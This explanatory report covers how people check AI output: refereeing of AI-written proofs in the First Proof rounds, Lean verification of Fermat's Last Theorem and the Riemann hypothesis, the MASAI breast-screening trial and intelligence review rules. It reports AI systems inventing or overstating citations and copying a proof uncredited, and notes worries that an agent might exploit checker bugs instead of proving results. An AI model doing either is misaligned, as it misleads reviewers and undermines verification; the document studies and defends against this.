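The February and June rounds are part of First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In February, the organisers released ten problems, gave anyone a week to attempt them, and then published their own solutions. *First Proof* (2026) reports that they also tried the problems on two leading models of the time, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

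The organisers did not grade the proofs. People discussed them on a public message board, and any agreement they reached served as the verdict. Nobody was assigned to check a particular proof, so one from a famous company probably attracted more readers than one from an unknown participant. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers soon found some solutions nearly impossible to check. They also had trouble telling how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

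OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes how the company had its model and ChatGPT go back and forth to verify and tidy up proofs. For some problems, staff then chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI thought one of its proofs was probably correct, but decided it was wrong after the organisers commented on it and other mathematicians examined it. OpenAI's staff had therefore missed the error, and ChatGPT may have too.

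The outside readers had some advantages, since the organisers already knew how to solve the problem and the volunteers had not spent a week trying to produce a solution. OpenAI calls its effort "a fast sprint" and says it was less clean than a controlled evaluation would be. But volunteers can catch errors only in the proofs they choose to read, and the February round offered no incentive to read the dull ones.

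### Thirty referees in two days

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more formal round. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. One system produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions. Thirty experts, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to referee them. The solutions carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so the referees did not know which system had written each one.

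Each solution went to two or three referees. The editors assigned more referees to solutions that looked intricate, relying partly on quick opinions from the people who had set the problems. At two or three reports per solution, the total was between 78 and 117, an average of 2.6 to 3.9 per referee. On Problem 9, for example, three referees wrote ten reports.

If the referees worked eight hours a day, they had roughly four to six hours for each report on a proof of up to 12 pages. Together they would have spent 480 hours, or about 12 per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems, took 5.8 hours to write nine of its ten solutions. At 12 hours each, checking those nine would have taken the referees about 110 hours.

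The referees gave most weight to correctness and chose one of four grades. The editors then read the reports and settled on a single verdict for each solution.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or correct mathematics with poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to fix | 3 |
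| Reject | A strategy that may not be salvageable | 19 |

The organisers counted the top two grades as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician from the field fixing the error. If the referee would trust that person's correction without reviewing it, the revision was minor, and otherwise it was major. This test measures how much more checking a solution needs, which may have little to do with the length of the correction. The four analysts could use it too, since a corrected page number doesn't need another check but a rewritten conclusion does.

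A correct and comprehensible solution was guaranteed a rating of at least "minor revisions", however badly it used its sources. Three systems passed Problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had also set the problem. One of them followed parts of his paper line by line, including the labels, without citing it. The editors say a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for that.

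### Keeping the referees' judgments separate

Referees could ask each other mathematical questions, but only for clarification, and had to reach their own judgments. This rule let a referee get help with an unfamiliar definition without learning whether a colleague thought the proof was right. In Cymek's inspection experiments, people who worked without seeing a partner's marks did well as pairs, though her participants could not talk at all. Strict separation is harder when referees spend two days in the same building. The editors report that the referees "debated" whether one solution to Problem 8 deserved rejection or major revisions.

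The same people also read several solutions to the same problem. One referee on Problem 1 repeated a criticism from another review because two of the solutions were so similar. Having one referee read similar solutions saves time, since a referee who has understood an argument can recognise it again. But if that referee misunderstands the argument, the mistake affects both grades.

The two referees for Submission A on Problem 1, a question in computability theory, agreed that the mathematics was right but disagreed about how much the writing should count. One recommended minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other called the solution essentially flawless, despite noticing that a description of the proof's strategy, which the argument didn't rely on, was misleading and perhaps false. The editors chose minor revisions.

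The editors were not entirely consistent about that boundary. On Problem 6, they gave the top grade to two solutions whose referees had also raised only issues of exposition. Since both grades count as a pass, this inconsistency did not change how many problems each system solved. They rejected the disputed solution to Problem 8, again choosing the lower of the two grades under discussion.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often referees differed. To build a test for automatic proof checkers, the researchers took the June reports and dropped one error-filled system, which left about 29 solutions. The referees agreed on 16 of these, and the researchers kept only those. Some of the other disagreements may have been like the one on Problem 1, where nobody doubted the proof.

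### A wrong word in a citation

The hardest errors to catch were in proofs that looked complete. Problem 5 concerned an equation for a quantity that spreads like heat while random noise disturbs it. The question was whether the equation has at most one *invariant measure*, meaning a pattern of long-run behaviour that the equation leaves unchanged. Submission C, written by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, was presented as a full proof that it does.

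The proof correctly showed that one such pattern exists. To show there is no other, it used a published result about how the equation behaves from different starting points. ChatGPT cited the result as holding everywhere, but it holds only *almost everywhere*, meaning it can fail on a set of starting points that has zero probability under the known pattern. A second pattern could involve only those points, so the argument does not rule one out.

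ChatGPT called this step the "key point". The rest of the proof followed if a reader accepted the citation, and the editors note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. Finding it required knowing the cited result or looking it up. All three referees rejected the solution, but the editors quote only one referee's explanation of the mistake, so it isn't clear whether each of them found it separately.

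Some errors were much easier to spot. On Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. A third referee adds little on an error like this, but might catch one like the error on Problem 5 that the other two miss.

### Why the proofs took so long to check

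The referees often complained that the AI systems explained routine steps in great detail and rushed through the difficult ones. One solution to Problem 9 included a justification of the equation (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. On Problem 8, ChatGPT wrote at length about easy material, then covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. Referees still have to read the easy material because it could contain an error.

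Referees also spent time doing mathematics that the AI systems should have done. In the disputed solution to Problem 8, ProofCouncil, a system built by academics in Zurich and Aarhus, presented a key claim as a known fact, but one of its two citations proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it. On Problem 3, referees constructed a counterexample to show that another system's lemma was false.

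Even correct proofs could be tiring to check. A referee who judged one solution to Problem 6 technically flawless said it was still "quite difficult to check line-by-line". For two of the geometrical problems, none of the solutions included the diagrams that mathematicians in those fields expect. One system's solution to Problem 7 didn't specify the method for its central calculation, so the referees had to work out which method it was.

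Knowing the answer sometimes made checking quicker. The referees rejected one solution to Problem 8 straight away, partly because it was an attempt to prove something false. They would not have had that shortcut on an unsolved problem. Some systems also flagged their proofs as incomplete, which helped the referees see where to look.

### Penalties for wrong proofs

First Proof tried to reduce this burden in its third round. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade five systems, and First Proof (2026) published the results on 14 October. Reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and could now give a wrong solution a negative score. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that negative scores make the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation.

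If a correct solution scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, a system gains on average by answering only when its solution is more likely to be right than wrong. Without the penalty, it would lose nothing by submitting a proof that was probably wrong, and two or three experts would have to read it.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives each system's scores. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

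| System | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 |

Siege, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, held back five solutions, which saved the reviewers 10 to 15 reports. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, submitted ten proofs, all with major errors. Reviewers wrote 20 to 30 reports on them, more than a fifth of the total. Siege did not take part in June, so the results don't show whether the penalty made it more cautious.

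Better mathematics did not always come with better citations. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but reviewers found its citations adequate on only four of the ten, so a reviewer would still have had to look up many of the sources.

### Two proofs that nobody had to read

A Lean proof sets out each step in a formal language. A small program called the *kernel* accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory check a proof this way by hand, but there are generally so many steps that the checking is left to a computer.

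In August 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, but nobody had written all of it in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an eleven-day run in which people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. A team of Claude agents wrote and proved 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines.

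The agents usually checked whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early. In one exchange, an agent told another that its claim about a family of functions was wrong, and the second agent dropped its plan. These checks saved work, but the final result did not depend on them, because a correctly working kernel would not accept a proof of a false statement.

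Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading his own project to formalise the theorem, to look at the code. His computer ran out of memory. He writes on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that he told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he compiled the proof and used another program to confirm that it proved the right statement. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard says he had already been 99.9% sure the theorem was proved, so the exercise mainly showed what AI could now formalise.

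The Riemann hypothesis was different because mathematicians had never proved it. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

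| Part of the work | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or vetting the formal statement | Anthropic staff wrote one line | Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib |
| Writing the proof | Claude agents | Alpöge and Claude |
| Compiling the code | Anthropic and Buzzard | Dozens of people |
| Confirming that the code proves that statement | Buzzard, with a comparison program | Community members, with two comparison programs |
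| Checking the steps | Lean and external checking programs | Lean's kernel and several other checkers |

The Riemann work was easy to divide. Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Michael Rubinstein at Waterloo each used Claude Code to run a set of checks on their own university's computers. Separate programs determined whether each check passed, so neither mathematician had to trust Claude's opinion of the proof. Both published enough for others to repeat their work.

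### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false because it lets *a*, *b* and *c* be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as properly written, but it would not accept a proof of it.

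A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally assumed that *a*, *b* and *c* were all odd. The sum of two odd numbers is even, so *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* could never equal *cⁿ*. Lean would accept a very short proof of this because every step would be correct, but the proof would cover only a trivial case of Fermat's theorem.

The definitions behind a statement need checking as well. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Stating it in Lean takes only a couple of lines because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its formal statement depends on far more code, about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Buzzard had not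 met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups in it.

Readers also need to check that the Lean code covers the result they care about. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many accompanied by Lean code. Of the 290 results with code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. A few days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

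Someone also has to check the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, because an author could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. In both *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms.

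Finally, the checking software could be wrong. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that, assuming standard set theory, it cannot accept a false result.

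Running the same program many times can expose a faulty computer or an altered download, but finding a bug in the program itself usually takes a separately written checker. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got the same output, and several different checkers accepted that output.

Someone still had to interpret the programs' results. Sutherland found that two older checkers declined the proof, rather than rejecting it, because they could not handle one kind of definition in the code. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. Another checker ran out of its allotted steps on five of the 175,187 files and passed them once he raised the limit. A volunteer in a hurry could have mistaken either result for a flaw in the proof.

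### How much work the machine removes

A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the Riemann proof. The con-leche checker took just over three minutes on a machine running 64 threads. People still had to prepare the files and wait for slower checks, but a longer proof did not give them more to read. The June referees, by contrast, had roughly twice as much to read when a proof had twice as many pages.

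Lean also settles most disagreements about individual steps. The referees on Problem 8 had to decide whether a missing step was probably true and how much work it would take to prove. A Lean proof with that gap would not pass, however plausible the missing step seemed, so an editor would have nothing to decide until someone filled it.

Machine checking can certify a proof without explaining it. The day after the Riemann proof was certified, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims, which it does not prove, and lists what remains to be written up. Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true before they had a full account of why. Understanding the proof before accepting it would have taken them much longer than a day.

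Most mathematics is still written in ordinary prose. By Leech and colleagues' count, only 42% of the results that OpenAI released in October had complete Lean proofs. Buzzard expects automatic translation into Lean to make reviewing papers far less painful. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, also support large-scale formalisation, but warn that a rushed effort could do lasting damage.

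Outside mathematics, translation is not the only difficulty. One of the four analysts' findings might be that a company lost customers because its prices rose. The analysts can't prove this from axioms. They have to judge whether the sources are reliable, whether the sources support the claim that higher prices caused the loss, and whether another document contradicts them. Two competent people can disagree about these judgments after reading the same evidence.

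Programs can still do parts of the job, such as redoing arithmetic, running tests on code, or confirming that a quotation appears on the page cited. A search of Guth's paper would have exposed the theorem that ChatGPT invented for Problem 4. The mistake in Problem 5 would have been harder to catch that way, because a relevant result did exist and someone had to notice that it was weaker than ChatGPT claimed.

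## Breast screening with readers assigned by an AI risk score

A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening used an AI's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial involved a group of people checking a fallible AI, but it did not vary the time they had. The pressure in screening comes from a staff shortage and a daily caseload, not from a single deadline. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028. An individual mammogram can usually wait. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a test at NHS sites in which the first human reading typically came more than two days after the X-ray.

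### Ordinary double reading

In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and either can propose recalling the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting decides. In the Skåne region of Sweden, the second reader sees the first one's assessment, while German programmes require two independent readings. Of the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, one sent a case to arbitration only when the readers disagreed, and the other whenever at least one reader wanted a recall.

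Danish records show roughly how much a second reader adds. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of more than 250,000 mammograms, the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers. Double reading with arbitration caught 73.9%, with almost no change in false alarms. If two readers each caught 63.7% and their misses were independent, together they would catch 87%. The actual figure is lower partly because the study also counted cancers diagnosed up to two years later, some of which were probably invisible to both readers, and because arbitration can overrule a reader who was right.

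### How the MASAI trial assigned readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had ordinary double reading without AI. For the other half, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's 2023 interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes what happened after the scoring.

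Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. Examinations that the program failed to score had ordinary double reading.

Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image, but radiologists had to read the image without the marks before switching them on. The program flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

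The AI could not recall anyone by itself. A radiologist made the decision or sent a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a reading session to choose which group's mammograms to read.

### Cancers found, false alarms and workload

The trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the final results. The figures for false alarms and workload come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström,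 Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| Outcome | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

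The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

The headline of ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the evidence. The AI group had 43 aggressive interval cancers, compared with 59 in the other group, and 38 large interval cancers, compared with 48, but chance could explain either difference.

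The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while only 11 fewer appeared later. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have had similar numbers of cancers to begin with. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within the two years otherwise. Finding them early may have spared some women a more serious illness, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

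Hernström and colleagues give some reasons for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Low-grade, non-invasive cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Results from later screening rounds should show whether early detection reduced the number of advanced cancers.

The interim report found 44.3% fewer readings with AI, and the full trial found 44.2%. These totals include the readings at consensus meetings. Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone would refer more cases to those meetings, but the referral rate hardly changed. They did not measure the time saved, but estimated that the 36,886 readings avoided by the interim stage would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months at 50 readings an hour. The true saving would be smaller if radiologists spent longer on each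 image when they read alone or had the AI's marks to consider.

### Why one reader was usually enough

Most of the cancers were in the small group of examinations that still had two readers. The table gives the interim figures for the AI group.

| AI score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
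| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of examinations had a score of 10, and these contained 85% of the cancers found. The other examinations still had one reader each, so this was safer than the arrangement in the first section's break-even calculation, which left findings unchecked.

If a second reading and arbitration raised detection in roughly the same proportion as in Denmark, they would have found about six more cancers among the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, or one for every 6,000 or so extra readings. Under the same assumption, the second reading would account for about 29 of the 208 cancers among the examinations with a score of 10, or one for every 100 readings.

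This estimate could be too low, because the table includes only cancers that somebody found. Cancers that screening misses are less concentrated at the top of the scale. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a 2026 study of Norwegian data, found that the program version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers. Under the trial's rules, most of the others would have had one reader. But a second reader would probably have caught few of them. Ordinary screening in Norway had already missed these cancers, and Lång and colleagues cite estimates that only 20% to 30% of interval cancers looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

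### Triage, marks or extra care

Triage can explain why detection did not fall, but not why it rose by 29%. The marks may have helped radiologists notice more, and high scores may have made them look harder or be more willing to recall a woman. The trial introduced triage, scores and marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The designers wanted the scores to influence radiologists. Lång and colleagues expected that they would raise fewer false alarms when they knew a case was low-risk and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. Sorting cases can influence radiologists even if they don't see a score. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 reader study, warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold for raising a concern when a list contains an unusually high proportion of cancers.

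Other studies suggest that showing radiologists the AI's output mattered. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which detection rose by 13.8% when radiologists had AI support, in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by about 4%, and radiologists did not see the AI's results during their own readings. But the two studies used different software and were designed to answer different questions, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of showing radiologists the AI's marks.

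Radiologists' practice with the AI may also have affected detection. At the interim stage, they had detected 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the other group. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones gives about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 4.6 without it among the last 26,000 women, a difference of more than 50%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it. But the change in the difference between the groups is small enough to be due to chance, and some early cancers may have entered the records late.

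A trial with four groups could separate some of these explanations. One group would have ordinary double reading, the second triage without marks or visible scores, the third marks and scores without triage, and the fourth all three. Using different radiologists in each group would also help, because in MASAI the same radiologists read for both groups, and anything they learned from the AI could have improved their unaided readings.

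### When the AI's opinion is wrong

An earlier experiment gave reason to expect that wrong scores would do more harm. In the 2023 mammogram study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 12 of the 40 AI suggestions were deliberately wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of those cases.

Those radiologists had no colleague to check their answers. In MASAI, two readers examined each case with a score of 10, and they knew that a high score was not a diagnosis. In the interim results, 13 of every 14 women with that score had no cancer found at screening. Radiologists disagreed with the AI even about the riskiest cases, recalling only 38.9% of the women with the special flag despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

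A falsely low score is more dangerous because it removes the second reader and gives the remaining one reason to think there is probably nothing to find. MASAI suggests that this did not happen often enough to outweigh the benefits of the AI, but it does not show that radiologists resisted falsely low scores. Lång and colleagues warn that people could rely on the AI too much as they grow used to it.

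A newer experiment found that radiologists were more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers and showed them the marks of a first reader, which was either an AI or one of five other radiologists. For half of the cases, the researchers told them which it was. The odds that the second reader would correct a mistake were about twice as high when the AI had made it. Telling the second readers which it was raised the share of cases with a correction from 13.6% to 19.1%.

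Even so, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. Second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks. With AI and human first readers combined, second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. The missed cancers may have been harder to see, but rejecting a mark is also easier than noticing that one is missing. Cancers were far more common in this experiment than in real screening, which probably made the readers more suspicious.

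### Settling disagreements with an AI

When an AI replaces a reader or joins as an extra one, someone has to settle its disagreements with the human readers. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues counted what happened to the flagged cases.

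| Flagged by | Cases | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The discussions gave human opinions more weight than the results justified. When two radiologists suspected cancer and the AI did not, more than half of the women were recalled, but very few had cancer. Agreement between the AI and one radiologist was a much better sign of cancer, perhaps because a person and a program are less likely to make the same mistake than two people with similar training.

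In the discussions, the readers may have picked out the few real cancers among the cases that only the AI had flagged and rightly dismissed the rest. The table therefore does not show that they should have recalled many more of those cases. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers planned to follow up the women to see how many of the dismissed cases were missed cancers.

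Warren and colleagues used old mammograms from 45,602 women who already had more than three years of follow-up. They compared the original two readers with the original first reader paired with a Google AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. The final results were similar with and without the AI.

Before arbitration, the AI pairing flagged 32% of the cancers that later became interval cancers, compared with 15% for the two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. The arbitrators therefore eliminated most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

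Overruling the AI was still usually right. The arbitrators rejected 2,307 of its false alarms and 93 of its correct recalls, or about 25 false alarms for each cancer. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of those 93 cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. Arbitrators could also compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI did not use. A lack of change since the last screening may have persuaded them that a suspicious area was harmless.

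The AI halved the ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%, and by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. But their counts imply a reduction of about a third at each centre, close to the 32% in a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

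Extra checks need not take long if experienced readers do them. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a 2026 UK study, an AI sent 1,345 additional cases to senior readers for arbitration. They handled about 90% of these at least as fast as a routine mammogram, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. In a simulation with a stricter threshold, the AI sent them 896 cases, which included ten of the 11 cancers. The other 449 checks had found one cancer. Whether those extra checks were worthwhile depends on what else the readers could have done with the time.

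### What made the division of labour testable

MASAI could measure the effect of removing a second reader because readers in the screening programme answered the same question about tens of thousands of similar images. The trial needed that many because fewer than two in 1,000 women had interval cancers. Even with 100,000 participants, its main result remained considerably uncertain.

The researchers could also find out who had cancer without relying on another radiologist's opinion of the same image. Biopsies settled most of the recalls, and the cancer registry revealed cases that appeared later, though some answers took two years.

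The trial also used the same version of the AI throughout. In the Norwegian comparison, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the version in the trial. Upgrading during the trial would have changed which women had two readers. Warren and colleagues also cite a case in which an X-ray manufacturer's software update changed an AI's performance, so a programme that relies on triage has to keep measuring the AI's performance.

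The four analysts have only forty findings, on different subjects, and may never learn which were wrong. An organisation that produces thousands of similar findings could copy more of the Swedish method. It could give a second check to some low-risk findings chosen at random and have someone thoroughly verify a sample from both groups, including findings nobody had questioned.

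## Intelligence analysis and the checking of military targets

US intelligence agencies have detailed written rules for reviewing each other's analysis. Most of these rules predate analysts' use of language models, so they show how a large organisation divides up checking but not how well its methods catch an AI's errors. In the war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military used AI to help select targets quickly, and on the first day a missile hit a school. That case involved groups, fallible AI and time pressure, but no researcher controlled these conditions, and much of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials.

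### How agencies review an assessment

A US intelligence assessment usually starts as an analyst's draft. A supervisor reads it, and so do colleagues who cover related subjects, often in other agencies. They see the draft's conclusion before they judge the evidence, so the checking is sequential rather than blind.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, sets common rules for these drafts. Its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires an endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The endnote should cite the most original source that has the information, and readers who open that source should be able to see why it is relevant. Analysts must also describe what affects a source's quality, including how old its information is and whether it still holds.

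ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Directive 203, requires analysts to separate what their sources report from their own assumptions and conclusions, and to consider other plausible explanations. They also have to use fixed terms for probability, such as "likely" for 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%.

The directive treats confidence separately from probability. An analyst may think a company will probably lose customers but have little confidence in that judgment because it rests on a single old document. The directive doesn't let the analyst state both confidence and probability in the same sentence, because a reader of "low confidence that it is likely" wouldn't know which of the two was low.

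Under the directive, agencies are to tell the reader when they disagree about something significant. They can sometimes present two views and leave the reader to choose, whereas radiologists have to decide whether to recall a woman. An analyst who thinks a product breaks the standards can complain within the agency and then to an ombuds, who can arbitrate, though probably not in time if the argument starts an hour before a briefing.

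A group can record a dissent and still not act on it. In 2002, US intelligence agencies wrote an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in under three weeks. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the majority's judgment that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme, and the estimate included its objection. The bureau was right, but the majority's view remained the estimate's main judgment.

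The agencies agreed that Iraq had biological weapons, but a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that this view relied heavily on a defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. Their agreement therefore added little, because they were relying on the same man.

Agencies also evaluate a selection of products against the standards after publication. Van Gelder (2019) questions whether ODNI's rating scale for these evaluations is reliable, meaning that different raters would give similar scores, and whether it measures quality at all. Even on a sound scale, a high score would show only that a product followed the standards, not that its conclusion was true.

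### When a report is urgent

ODNI's Directive 203 tells agencies to apply its standards in a way that suits a product's "production timeline", but does not list which steps they may shorten. Directive 206 allows an agency to send out a product without full sourcing in a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation if including the sourcing isn't feasible. The agency must then reissue the product with its sources as soon as it can, and within 30 days.

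A second checker needs the missing endnotes more than anything else. Without them, a supervisor can still notice a contradiction or an unclear sentence, but can't easily compare a claim with its source. If each endnote would save a checker five minutes of searching, forty findings without endnotes would take an extra 200 minutes to check, most of the 240 minutes that the four analysts have between them.

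Reissuing the product creates a record that others can check later, but it helps the original reader only if they see the new version while the decision can still change. The four analysts could adopt a stricter version of the rule by marking the unchecked findings in their briefing and naming who will check each one afterwards.

### Two ways to challenge a conclusion

Intelligence agencies teach *structured analytic techniques*, set procedures for questioning a conclusion. One of the best known is *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each item fits each explanation, and favour the one with the least evidence against it.

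Suppose the AI has concluded that a company lost customers because it raised its prices. The analysts could compare that explanation with two others, a new competitor and a billing fault. Falling revenue fits all three, so it doesn't help the analysts choose between them. A document showing that most customers left before the price rise counts strongly against the AI's explanation. Looking for such evidence is meant to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

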